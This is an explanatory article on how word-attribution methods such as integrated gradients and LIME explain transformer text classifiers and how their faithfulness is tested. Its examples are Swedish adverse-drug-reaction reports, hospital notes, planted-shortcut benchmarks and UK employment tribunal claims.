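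Dürlich and colleagues computed explanations for 2,997 other reports from 2017 to 2020, which they had used to choose the training settings but not for training. They used two gradient methods, integrated gradients and expected gradients. For integrated gradients, they compared each report with a blank text of the same length, made of the placeholder tokens that BERT models learn to fill in (or, for GPT-SW3, tokens for unknown text). For expected gradients, they compared it with the other reports. High scores therefore mark words that make a report look more serious than a text without content (integrated gradients) or than other reports (expected gradients).

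They added up the scores of word pieces to get a score for each word, then combined the word scores across reports with the normalised score that Saynova and colleagues used for the Swedish party debates. This produced two ranked lists of about 17,600 words for each classifier. Positive scores always indicate "serious".

### The assessors' own search terms

Before the agency had a classifier, its assessors searched reports marked as non-serious for 47 words and word segments that suggested the reports were serious. The list includes "död" (death), "missfall" (miscarriage), "propp" (clot), "puls" (pulse) and the segments "epilep" and "hallucin". Segments catch different forms of a word but can also match irrelevant words. The list matched 220 words in the explained reports, about 1% of the vocabulary.

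If the classifiers had learned what the assessors look for, these words should have higher scores than the rest. They did, for every model and with both methods:

| Model | Integrated gradients, search terms | Integrated gradients, other words | Expected gradients, search terms | Expected gradients, other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KB-BERT | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.072 | 0.004 |
| SweDeClin-BERT | 0.063 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
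| AER-BERT | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.100 | 0.006 |
| GPT-SW3 | 0.070 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.006 |

A scoring method might give medical words higher scores regardless of what the classifier has learned. To check this, Dürlich and colleagues also explained each model before fine-tuning, when its final classification layer still had random weights. All the average scores then lay between −0.006 and 0.006. For AER-BERT, integrated gradients still gave the search terms significantly higher scores than other words, at 0.0056 against 0.0022. This can happen by chance, because the network already represents medical words in similar ways and a random final layer may favour them as a group. The gap was about eleven times as large after fine-tuning, so most of that larger gap comes from what AER-BERT learned from the labels.

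The comparison is an easy test to pass because assessors wrote the search terms to find reports they would consider serious, and also supplied the labels. Any classifier that predicts those labels fairly well would probably give the search terms positive scores. Passing the test does not show how much the predictions depend on other words, although a failure would have been a clear warning.

### Ranking the five criteria

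To compare the scores with the criteria, Dürlich and colleagues made a group of words for each criterion with the help of MeSH, a standard medical vocabulary, and its Swedish version. They included only words found in the explained reports. The hospital group has 179 words, counting inflections, abbreviations and misspellings. The other groups have 33 words for death, 20 for disability, 10 for danger to life and 4 for birth defects.

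They measured the importance of a group as

importance = μ / (1 + σ)

where μ is the average score of its words and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. Suppose one group has scores of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, and another has −0.40, 0.10 and 0.60. Both average 0.10, but the standard deviations are 0.02 and 0.50, so the importances are 0.098 and 0.067. The formula favours groups whose words consistently point towards "serious".

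The size of this penalty depends on the scale of the scores. A group with an average of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.10 has an importance of 0.073, which ranks it above the group with 0.067. If all the scores were a tenth as large, the first group would have 0.0079 and rank below the second, with 0.0095. Dürlich and colleagues compare rankings of groups instead of raw values because some models produce much more extreme scores than others. The formula can still affect those rankings, because it penalises variation more heavily in a model with large scores.

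All five groups had positive importance in all four models, although nobody had given the models the criteria. With expected gradients, death ranked first for every model. Disability ranked second for every model except GPT-SW3, for which hospital care ranked second. With integrated gradients, death was among the top two for every model and disability was also fairly important. Danger to life ranked first for GPT-SW3 but much lower for the others. Birth defects ranked last with both methods, which may only be because the group consisted of four rare words.

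Some of these positions depend on how the researchers sorted the words. They put cardiac arrest and miscarriage under death, but accept that cardiac arrest could go under danger to life and miscarriage under birth defects. The death group also includes words for suicide, which scored especially high. If some of these words refer to suicidal thoughts, part of the score for "death" comes from reports that don't involve a death.

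The average also gives a misspelling found once the same weight as the usual word for "hospital". This could lower the hospital group's score, since it has the most variants, even if the classifiers respond strongly to its common words. The ranking therefore does not show which criterion contributes most to the predictions, which would also depend on how often each criterion comes up in the reports.

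### Ambulances, hallucinations and fainting

Dürlich and colleagues also looked for important words without starting from the criteria. They used an algorithm to group the 8,000 highest-scoring words from each model by similarity of meaning, and one annotator named the groups. On average across the models, suicide, ambulance and hallucination were the three most important groups with both methods. Fainting, heart rate, liver problems, breathing disorders, epilepsy and fractures also ranked high with integrated gradients.

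Many of these topics are missing from the five criteria groups but could meet the sixth criterion. An epileptic seizure, for example, can be an important medical event even if the patient stays at home. The comparison with five criteria may therefore understate how much of the classifiers' vocabulary is appropriate. The word "ambulance" is less direct evidence of seriousness, since it often goes with a hospital stay but an ambulance crew may treat a patient who then goes home.

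The models weighted the topics differently. With expected gradients, the ambulance group had an importance of 0.44 in AER-BERT and 0.04 in SweDeClin-BERT. With integrated gradients, the fainting group had an importance of 0.20 in SweDeClin-BERT and 0.04 in AER-BERT. Raw values are not strictly comparable between models, but fainting ranked first among the groups in SweDeClin-BERT and much lower in AER-BERT.

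The groups cover only a small part of the high-scoring words. The four lists from integrated gradients contained 13,909 different words, and the algorithm left 12,547 of them, or 90%, without a group. The cut-off was also loose, since 8,000 words is almost half of the vocabulary. Four random lists of that size would together contain about 16,000 different words. The lists from expected gradients contained 15,347, so they overlapped only slightly more than random lists.

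### How far the rankings agree

Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings by comparing the order of every pair of words:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. With integrated gradients, the values between two different models ranged from 0.22 to 0.34. At 0.34, the models put 67% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. With expected gradients, the values were only 0.07 to 0.10. Many of the words have scores near zero, so their order means little. When Dürlich and colleagues compared only the words that matched the assessors' search terms, the values for integrated gradients rose to between 0.35 and 0.49.

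Although SweDeClin-BERT and AER-BERT were both trained on medical text, they agreed less with each other across the whole vocabulary (0.28) than either did with the general KB-BERT (0.33 and 0.34).

Even training the same model twice would produce some disagreement, because training starts from random weights in the final layer and uses the reports in random order. Dürlich and colleagues therefore trained KB-BERT ten times with the same settings and compared the resulting rankings.

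| Average agreement (τ) | Integrated gradients, all words | Integrated gradients, search terms | Expected gradients, all words | Expected gradients, search terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training runs of KB-BERT | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Four different models | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

With integrated gradients, word rankings differ considerably more between models than between repeated runs of one model, so the choice of model affects which words rank high. The researchers compared repeated runs only for KB-BERT, and the other models may vary more or less between runs.

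Much of the disagreement under expected gradients probably comes from noise in its estimates rather than differences between the ten classifiers, because integrated gradients ranked the same classifiers' words fairly consistently. A single word's place in the expected gradients rankings is therefore not very reliable. The averages for the search terms are more reliable, because noise in 220 scores largely cancels out.

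### Errors in the labels

Dürlich and colleagues found very few words with unusual scores when they first examined the misclassified reports, and they began to suspect the labels. Under European guidance, assessors should not downgrade a report that the reporter has marked as serious, even if nothing in it meets the criteria. Assessors do upgrade reports marked as non-serious when they find a criterion that applies. The agency's data therefore contains reports labelled "serious" whose text gives no reason for the label.

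One assessor relabelled the 345 reports that both GPT-SW3 and SweDeClin-BERT had misclassified, using only the text that the models had seen. Of these reports, 277 had been labelled serious and 68 non-serious. The assessor judged 65% of the first group to be non-serious and 44% of the second to be serious, which changed about 210 of the 345 labels (61%). According to the paper's main text, more than half of the labels changed in both groups, which contradicts its figure of 44% for the second.

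The rule against downgrading can explain the changes among the missed reports, but not those among the false alarms, where the recorded label was "non-serious". Dürlich and colleagues suggest that missing context may have contributed, since a full report also contains other form fields and attachments. These could have shown the original assessor that a case was not serious despite an alarming description.

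Ordinary disagreement between assessors is unlikely to explain a share as high as 61%, because the two assessors in the earlier study differed from the recorded labels in only 20% and 22% of a general sample. But reports that two classifiers got "wrong" will naturally include many with wrong labels, so the figure is weak evidence about the rest of the data. Correcting these labels also automatically raises both models' accuracy on the 2,997 reports by about seven percentage points, because each changed label now matches the models' prediction.

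The training data came from the same process and presumably has similar errors. If a report is labeled serious but describes nothing serious, a classifier can fit the label only by using features unrelated to seriousness, such as the way the report is written.

### Phrases from the reporting form

Using the corrected labels, the researchers looked for words that scored very differently in correct and incorrect predictions. They found words such as "cough", "vaccination", "the emergency room" and the abbreviation for a blood test, and read roughly 130 reports per model containing them. Most of the words had no consistent effect. For example, "blood" scored higher in the serious reports that SweDeClin-BERT identified than in those it missed, but with GPT-SW3 it scored higher in the missed reports.

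The reporting form had several text fields, and the agency's software joined them into one text, adding field titles and standard phrases for some answers. Many of these insertions had negative scores, pointing towards "non-serious". Five of the six that the researchers examined appeared almost exclusively in reports from patients and other members of the public, whom regulators call consumers.

| Inserted phrase (translated) | Occurrences in training data | Share from consumers |
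|---|---|---|
| first reaction after medication: | 5,173 | 99.65% |
| reaction not treated | 3,853 | 99.77% |
| other causes of adverse reaction: | 3,433 | 99.65% |
| additional information | 2,123 | 99.06% |
| other information: | 1,903 | 0.08% |
| reaction treated | 1,591 | 99.43% |

Consumers sent 5,607 of the training reports. If no report contains the phrase "first reaction after medication" more than once, about 92% of these consumer reports contain it. A classifier can therefore use the phrase to infer who wrote a report, without any information about the patient.

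This information could help the classifier predict the label if professionals report a higher share of serious reactions. *Factors associated with the completeness of information provided* (2025), a study of German reports, notes that physicians may report serious reactions more often than non-serious ones, whereas consumers also care about non-serious reactions that affect their quality of life. Dürlich and colleagues do not give the share of serious reports for each group in Sweden, so the strength of the link there is uncertain.

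The scores only partly support the idea that the classifiers use the phrases to recognise consumers. With integrated gradients, "first reaction after medication" and "reaction not treated" mostly scored as non-serious. But the scores for "additional information" and "other causes of adverse reaction" centred around zero, although these phrases identify consumers almost as well. A classifier does not need every marker of the same group, so it may have learned to rely on some and ignore others. The medical meaning of "reaction not treated" may also contribute to its score, since a reaction that needed no treatment is less likely to have been serious.

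### "Sometimes", "suddenly" and other references to time

The researchers noticed a similar pattern in references to time. "After", "day", "minute" and "sometimes" tended to score as non-serious in both models, while "year" and "suddenly" tended to score as more serious. They link these words to writing style, because consumers often describe at length how a reaction developed and affected their lives, while professionals write briefly and use medical terms. The review *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2021) describes the same difference. In the Swedish training data, consumers' reports averaged 614 characters and professionals' reports averaged 379.

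The raw figures overstate the link between time words and consumers. Consumers sent 47% of the reports but wrote about 59% of the text, because their reports were longer. If both groups used a word at the same rate, about 59% of its occurrences would therefore be in consumers' reports. "Sometimes" (89%) and "month" (75%) are well above this level, "day" (64%) and "week" (61%) are close to it, and "minute" (47%) is below it.

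"After" came from consumers in 63% of cases, but it is also part of the inserted phrase "first reaction after medication", in Swedish as in English. That phrase could account for more than half of the 8,481 occurrences of "after", so the word's score may have little to do with how consumers tell their stories.

The scores also do not consistently match the type of writer. "Minute" is relatively more common among professionals but scored as non-serious, while "suddenly" is more common among consumers, at 69%, but scored as more serious. Both scores could reflect medical meaning instead of writing style, since a reaction that lasted minutes may be mild and a sudden one may be an emergency. The evidence that style matters is therefore stronger for the inserted phrases than for the references to time.

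Both kinds of pattern had scores closer to zero with expected gradients, possibly because the comparison texts were real reports, nearly half of them presumably from consumers. When a report and its comparison text both contain "first reaction after medication", the phrase explains little of the difference between their predictions.

### Why the classifiers do worse on consumers' reports

These findings led Dürlich and colleagues to measure performance separately for the two groups of reporters. Recall was more than 20% lower for consumers' reports than for professionals' in all four models, and precision was 10–20% lower. Using the corrected labels improved the scores, but the differences between the groups remained.

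If a smaller share of consumers' reports are serious, precision should be lower for consumers. Suppose a classifier finds 60% of serious reports and correctly dismisses 95% of non-serious ones in both groups. If 45% of professionals' reports and 25% of consumers' reports were serious, its precision would be 91% for professionals and 80% for consumers. Recall does not depend on the share of serious reports in this way, so the recall gap needs another explanation.

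The classifiers may treat signs that a consumer wrote the report as evidence against seriousness. They may also recognise everyday descriptions less reliably, because a patient can describe fainting in many ways while a doctor writes "syncope". Label errors could also contribute if consumers more often tick "serious" for a reaction that disrupted their lives but met no criterion. A classifier that correctly classifies such a report as non-serious would appear to have missed a serious case. Relabelling would have removed only some of these cases, since it covered only errors that two particular models shared. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

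A classifier could respond to the right concepts and still fail because of a report's style. Suppose its log-odds score starts at −0.5. It adds 1.5 if the report mentions a hospital admission and subtracts 1.2 if the report contains a phrase from the consumer form.

| Report | Log-odds | Probability of "serious" |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, no admission | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Professional, admission | 1.0 | 0.73 |
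| Consumer, no admission | −1.7 | 0.15 |
| Consumer, admission | −0.2 | 0.45 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels the professional's report of an admission as serious but not the consumer's. "Admission" adds 1.5 to the score in both reports, so its average contribution would suggest that the classifier has learned the official hospital criterion, even though it missed every consumer's report of a hospital stay. Reporting style is a confounder in this example: it is associated with both the text and the label, and can be mistaken for medical evidence.

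Such a bias would work against the purpose of the tool, because the agency wants to find serious cases that reporters failed to mark. A consumer who writes that they spent a night in hospital may not know that a hospital stay is one of the criteria for seriousness.

### What the scores leave out

Dürlich and colleagues point out that attribution scores can show which words a model relies on but not why. "Reaction not treated" has the same negative score whether the classifier has learned that untreated reactions are milder or that consumers report fewer serious ones.

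The researchers also acknowledge that scores for single words, averaged over many reports, lose context, such as the difference between "I was admitted to hospital" and "I did not need to go to hospital". In individual explanations, they found that high scores did not always fall on the parts of a report relevant to its assessment.

The "non-serious" category may have no features of its own beyond the absence of anything serious. A report of a mild rash, for example, may contain no words that indicate it is non-serious. A classifier trained on two classes can still learn whatever is common in non-serious reports, including the titles of form fields.

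The answer affects which comparison text makes sense. Comparing a consumer's report with a blank text produces scores that mix the effects of its medical content and its form phrases. Comparing it only with non-serious reports from other consumers would largely cancel out the shared phrases and show the effect of the medical content. Comparing it with professionals' reports of similar reactions would better show the effect of style.

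## Whether word scores show what the classifier uses

In the Swedish study, phrases from the reporting form counted against seriousness under integrated gradients but scored closer to zero under expected gradients. Both results can be right, because the methods compare a report with different texts. But a score can also misrepresent the classifier. Researchers have no correct word scores to check against in a transformer, so they test scores indirectly. They delete the top-ranked words, repeat the calculation, compare methods, or plant a cue in the training data and check whether a method finds it.

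### Deleting the top words or keeping only them

*ERASER* defines two widely used measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability after removal of the top-ranked words. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain:

comprehensiveness = f(text) − f(text without the top words)

sufficiency = f(text) − f(top words only)

High comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero suggest a faithful ranking. The example classifier gives "operators shall notify" a probability of 0.95. If a method ranks "notify" first, removing that word lowers the probability to 0.20 and keeping only that word gives 0.45, so comprehensiveness is 0.75 and sufficiency is 0.50. A method that ranks "operators" first does worse on both, with a comprehensiveness of 0.10 and a sufficiency of 0.75. With "shall" and "notify" as the top two words, comprehensiveness is still 0.75, but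 sufficiency improves to 0.10.

The results depend on how many words count as "top", so *ERASER* also averages them over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and includes random rankings for comparison. For a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, LIME's rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings. For an older type of network applied to long clinical trial reports, LIME's comprehensiveness was only 0.006, compared with −0.001 for random rankings.

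Comprehensiveness can be low even when the ranking is good, because redundant words can hide each other's effect, as they do in deletion scores. Some classifiers also depend on no particular word, as with the film-review model whose predictions barely changed without sentiment words. *Explanation Bias is a Product* tested classifiers trained on random labels, where there was nothing to learn. The plain gradient still strongly favoured certain positions in the text, but both measures were close to zero for all six scoring methods and so did not reveal this bias.

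The measures also favour methods that score words by deleting them. When only the top word is removed, comprehensiveness is the same calculation as the deletion score, so ranking words by deletion score gives the best possible value by definition. A method designed to find something else, such as what turns a permission into a duty, can score worse without being wrong.

### Deletion curves for hospital notes

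A deletion curve plots a classifier's confidence as the top-ranked words are removed one by one. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) worked with 467 hospital discharge summaries from patients with kidney stones and fine-tuned a transformer to predict whether a patient's stay was longer than the median. They drew deletion curves for 20 test notes by removing LIME's ten highest-ranked words in order.

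Removing the one or two words LIME ranked highest typically cut confidence sharply, but removals after the first three or four had little further effect. Random deletion lowered confidence more gradually. This comparison is good evidence that the classifier relied on the words at the top of LIME's list, because removing them mattered more than removing words at random.

Miok and colleagues conclude that the other highly ranked words contribute little and that readers may overinterpret them. The warning is sensible, but the curves don't measure how much each word contributes, because each word is removed only after every word ranked above it. In "operators shall notify", removing "shall" after "notify" changes nothing, although "shall" adds 0.40 to the full sentence. Confidence may also flatten simply because it is already low.

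### Repeat runs and sampling noise

Running LIME repeatedly on the same text and classifier shows whether its scores stay similar when it uses new, randomly altered copies of the text. Miok and colleagues list instability among LIME's problems, but they did not measure it this way.

A rough calculation suggests why long notes are difficult. Suppose each copy keeps about half of the words, and the classifier's output varies between copies with a standard deviation of 0.2 for reasons unrelated to a given word. The sampling error of that word's score is then about

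2 × 0.2 / √N

where N is the number of copies. With LIME's default of 5,000 copies, the error is about 0.006. If a note has 400 different words that together raise the probability by 0.5, the average word contributes 0.00125, less than a quarter of the error. A word that contributes 0.10 would stand out in every run, while most of the others would keep changing places. Such a list would also produce a deletion curve that falls sharply and then flattens.

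Using more altered copies of a text reduces the noise in LIME's word scores, but halving the error takes four times as many copies, and reducing it to 0.00125 would take about 100,000. Analysts who want only the few strongest words don't need that many.

An explanation can be repeatable without being faithful. A method that ranked words alphabetically would give the same list every time, and integrated gradients with a fixed baseline is repeatable even if the baseline is a poor choice. Retraining the classifier, as the Swedish researchers did with KB-BERT, is a different test because the new classifiers may really use different words, so changes in the scores are not necessarily errors.

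### What filtering out stop words can hide

Miok and colleagues also counted the words in LIME's top ten for each of 20 notes, 200 entries in all. The most frequent entries included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". After they filtered out stop words, symbols and other trivial entries, the list included "pain", "blood", "ureteral" and "cystoscopy", an examination of the bladder with a camera.

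Filtering makes the list look much more like medical reasoning, but it doesn't change the classifier. Suppose the ten scores for a note add up to 0.50, with 0.40 from underscores, "no" and "Your" and 0.10 from medical terms. Medical terms make up 20% of the total before filtering and 100% afterwards. Filtering therefore makes the classifier look more dependent on medical terms than it is, unless the removed scores were errors of the explanation method.

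Some of the removed entries may well be errors, but others could matter. "No" reverses the meaning of "fever" in "no fever". The underscores probably replace names and dates in the anonymised records, and records of longer stays may contain more dates. "Your" probably comes from instructions to the patient, and these could differ in length or wording between short and long stays. If the classifier relies on such features, a filter hides a shortcut that the explanation had revealed.

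Miok and colleagues attribute the high scores of uninformative words to their frequency or position, and warn that filtering can discard expressions that are meaningful in context. They show the list before and after filtering, which is better than showing only the filtered one. But readers cannot tell from the counts how much of the total score the filter removed, and reporting that share would help them judge the filtered list.

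The kind of text being explained also affects which words rank high. *Explanation Bias is a Product* examined classifiers that detect causal statements almost perfectly. For one classifier, LIME mostly highlighted causal verbs such as "produce" and "influence". Across explanation methods, function words and punctuation ranked high more often in texts without causal statements. A text that lacks positive evidence has no obvious words to highlight, so stop words near the top of its list are less surprising. The same may apply to notes on a short hospital stay.

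### Predictions on broken text

LIME and the deletion measures both depend on how a classifier responds to text with words removed. To examine these responses, Miok and colleagues wrote a short, medically coherent note about a patient with chest pain and used LIME to make 500 altered copies. For 86 of them (17%), the classifier predicted a long stay with a probability above 0.75. One of these, with a probability of 0.778, was missing "chest", "dyspnea" and "observation", as well as much of its grammar.

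Miok and colleagues regard these confident predictions on incoherent text as a fundamental flaw in methods that alter the input. Their example is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they do not give the probability for the intact note. If it was 0.95, a fall to 0.778 may be a reasonable response to the missing words. The damaged copy still mentioned diabetes, chronic disease, pain and nitroglycerin. The classifier was also trained on long summaries about kidney stones, which even the intact note did not resemble.

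*ERASER* provides stronger evidence of the problem. It tested a classifier that answers yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. The classifier gave its answer a probability 0.154 higher on average when it saw only LIME's top words than when it saw the full passage. The omitted text may have contained evidence against that answer, but the classifier may also be overconfident on fragments.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how much the measures depend on unnatural texts. They added a second model that detects whether a text is complete, contains only the top words, or has had them removed. For complete texts, the system normally returned the original prediction. For the others, it returned whatever probability improved the measures. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of one set of explanations from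 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the explanations. Even random explanations reached 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME without the second model. Developers are unlikely to build such a system by accident, but it shows that faithfulness scores can change while behaviour on real texts stays the same.

Comparing the effect of deleting the top-ranked words with the effect of deleting random ones is only a partial control. If both deletions remove the same number of words, the amount of damage to the text cannot explain a difference in effect, but the kind of damage still could, for example if the top-ranked words are verbs and most of the random ones are articles.

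A more thorough remedy is to train the classifier on altered texts as well, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness to require that scores predict the effects of changes to the input within a stated tolerance, and that the model was trained on changes of that kind. The second condition rules out many explanations of finished models, including most commercial ones, because users cannot retrain them.

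### Planting a known shortcut

Researchers can avoid guessing which words a classifier uses by making it rely on certain words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added invented tokens to copies of existing texts and labeled the copies according to those tokens. The copies made up about a sixth of the training data. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In another, the label depended on the order of two tokens, so a word-scoring method had to find both.

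Bastings and colleagues then checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcut. On test texts whose labels followed the shortcut, classifiers trained with it were almost 100% accurate, and those trained without it scored 50%. The planted tokens must therefore have been the most important words in those texts.

The researchers measured precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method ranked at the top. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. These are the results for short sentences from film reviews:

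| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

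When the shortcut was an ordered pair, the best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. A method's settings mattered just as much as the choice of method. Scoring each token by the length of its gradient vector found the single-token shortcut in BERT 99% of the time, but averaging the numbers in that vector found it only about 42% of the time. Integrated gradients did badly on BERT with a baseline of zeros, which its inventors recommend for text, and better with the placeholder tokens that the Swedish study also used.

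The tests partly support the defence that LIME needs more copies. For ordered pairs in long film reviews, its precision with BERT was 0.44 with 100 copies, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000. Precision barely rose after 1,000 copies, so the remaining errors had some other cause. Replacing words with a token for "unknown word" usually worked better than using BERT's mask token, and deleting words was worse on average than replacing them. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token did better because it had also appeared during BERT's fine-tuning, which fits the argument for using changes that are familiar to the model.

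A planted token that decides the label by itself is easier to find than a specialist term that contributes a little alongside many others, so passing this test is a minimum requirement. The length of the gradient has no sign, so it can identify an influential word but not which class the word supports. It is therefore unsuitable on its own for building separate lists of, for example, regulatory and non-regulatory words.

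Eshuijs and colleagues used a subtler shortcut. They planted actors' names in a small share of GPT-2's training reviews, then compared the scores of a planted name with those of random names in the same reviews. LIME separated planted names from random ones about as well as their new method did, and both did better than integrated gradients. The new method finds the parts of the network that push most strongly towards a label and traces which tokens they draw on. It runs the model once, whereas LIME ran it 3,000 times in this study. However, a transformer can collect information about a whole sentence at its final full stop, and the new method may then give the full stop a high score.

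*QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) uses a task that determines which sentence is the evidence, so nothing has to be planted. Its classifiers decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Removing the sentence that contains the answer changes the correct decision to "no", so that sentence should be the evidence for a correct "yes". Few legal or medical tasks link the label so clearly to one sentence.

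### When methods disagree

Many analysts run several explanation methods and trust the words on which the methods agree, but the methods can disagree sharply. An example from Bastings and colleagues applies four methods to BERT's prediction for one sentence about a film. Gradient length gave "eastwood" the highest score of any token, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could have found evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

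*Explanation Bias is a Product* cautiously suggests that explanations may be less reliable when they differ from those of other methods. In all six comparisons on artificial texts, the method that differed most from the others in the positions it favoured was also the most biased towards particular positions.

The planted shortcuts show that settling such disagreements by majority can give the wrong answer. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision in all nine tests on BERT, and both did poorly. The length of the gradient gave different scores, which were correct. Methods that calculate scores in similar ways can make the same errors, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

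### From early comparisons to large language models

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to find the best explanation method overall, comparing methods on three tasks and three types of network, including a transformer. To measure faithfulness, they masked words in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked how much the classifier's performance fell.

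Gradient methods did best on this measure. They also came first or second in every setting on an overall score that included consistency and agreement with human-marked evidence. LIME was the best of the other methods and came first in two of the nine settings. But with the LSTM on film reviews averaging 835 tokens, its overall score was 0.233, below the 0.343 that random rankings scored. Methods that were more faithful did not always agree more with people. For gradient times input, scoring each token by the length of its vector usually worked much better than averaging the vector's values, but for the plain gradient the choice made little difference.

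Later work has not confirmed gradient methods as a general choice. Bastings and colleagues had already shown that the ranking of methods depends on the network and the shortcut, and work on large language models has found that it also depends on the measure. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested scores for Llama and Mistral, two families of openly available models, mainly in versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They began with an existing measure of sufficiency that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. On film reviews, random scores got 0.132 and integrated gradients 0.089, but the random scores had an unfair advantage because they kept 80 words on average, compared with 18 for integrated gradients.

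After Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of the text, no method was clearly best on sufficiency. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods for one model and two for the other. Most methods did better than random scores only when more than about half of the text remained. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models needed that much context or the methods had misordered the top words. They did not test whether LIME or SHAP would do better.

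Language models can also make up for missing text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measured how generated text changed when the sentences that seemed to support it were removed. The effect was limited for every method, because a model can produce plausible text from memory. A model asked to classify a clause from a well-known law might likewise recall a deleted phrase, which would make the phrase appear unimportant.

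No method in these studies is reliable enough to use without testing. Since results vary with the model and settings, the most useful test is to plant a shortcut, preferably one that resembles the suspected problem, in a classifier of the same type. For a large commercial model that users cannot train, comparison with random deletion may be the only practical test.

### Words, phrases and medical entities

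Many of these difficulties depend on the unit that receives a score. In Miok and colleagues' invented note, deleting single words turned "chronic kidney disease" into "chronic disease", a real but different description, and "type 2 diabetes" into the fragment "type diabetes". If LIME treated each medical entity (a named condition, test or treatment) as one unit, it would keep or remove the whole expression. The copies would look more natural, and single-word scores would no longer dilute the phrase's effect.

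Larger units also reduce the effect of sampling noise. In the earlier calculation, grouping 400 words into 100 phrases would raise the average contribution from 0.00125 to 0.005, which is close to the sampling error of 0.006 with 5,000 copies.

Whether to score words or sentences depends on the task. Rychener and colleagues give the example of a passage containing "The capital of France is Paris". A classifier that checks whether the passage states the capital cannot rely on "Paris" alone, because the surrounding words show that it is the answer. Rychener and colleagues therefore score whole sentences. To get a sentence score from methods that score words, they try both the highest word score in the sentence and the sum of its word scores. The sum can favour long sentences, and the highest score can miss evidence spread over several words.

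Huang and Chan found a similar problem in a negative film review containing the phrase "very little positive". Their method highlighted the whole phrase, while other methods tended to highlight "positive" or nearby words. A list of single words could suggest that the classifier had misclassified praise as criticism, when it had correctly identified the phrase as critical.

Badly chosen units can hide a shortcut. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to 60 scanned documents. An identification code ranked first in 15 of them when the units followed the blocks of text on the page. With units that followed colour and position, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15. Repeat runs also agreed with each other more closely when the units were text blocks, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 compared with 0.79.

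Phrase-level units can hide words the classifier relies on if they cover only the vocabulary that experts expect. If an explanation of a hospital note scores only medical entities, it can never rank an underscore or "Your", which has the same effect as filtering out stop words. Analysts can avoid this by grouping known phrases and medical entities while keeping every other word, number and symbol as its own unit.

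## Testing reliance by removing or replacing words

A high attribution score for "discharge" suggests that the classifier's output would change if the notes used the word differently. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) describes this as a common goal for users, who want to infer from a feature's score in one input how the model would behave on similar inputs where that feature changes. Identifying a spurious cue is one example. The score therefore provides only a hypothesis about reliance, which may be wrong because the method misranked the words or because a word that affects the output for one text hardly affects performance on thousands of others.

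Researchers can test the hypothesis directly by changing the words and measuring performance on a whole test set, whereas a deletion curve covers one text at a time. A test that removes words or features is called an ablation.

### Sufficient, needed or replaceable

An ablation can test three different things: whether the words are sufficient for a classifier trained on nothing else to do well, whether the finished classifier needs them to make predictions, and whether a classifier retrained without them could do as well.

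Different tests can give different answers about the same word. In a hypothetical set of medical reports, "admitted" and "ward" always appear together, and only in serious cases. A classifier starts with log-odds of −2 and adds 2 for each word, so a report with both has a probability of 0.88 of being serious. A classifier trained on "admitted" alone would do equally well, so the word is sufficient. Deleting "admitted" from the test reports lowers the original classifier's probability to 0.50, which shows that this classifier depends on the word. But a classifier retrained without "admitted" would add 4 for "ward" and return to 0.88, so the word is also replaceable.

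Explanation methods also differ in which of these properties they reflect. According to *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change that alters the prediction, focus on whether a feature is necessary. Other methods tend to focus on whether it is sufficient. A word can therefore rank high with one method and low with another, and both rankings can be correct.

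### Two hundred phrases from employment tribunals

Watson and colleagues tested all three properties in their study of UK Employment Tribunal decisions. They used 13,253 written decisions covering 33,158 separate claims, such as unfair dismissal or unpaid wages. The task was to predict whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result, such as an order for more evidence.

Tribunals write these documents after deciding the case, so the text can reveal the result. The classifiers received only a description of the claim, averaging about six words, and a summary of the facts of about 80 words. Language models produced both, and the instructions for the summaries were designed to keep outcomes out of them. A language model also labelled the 32,030 training claims, while a human expert used the full decisions to label the 1,128 test claims.

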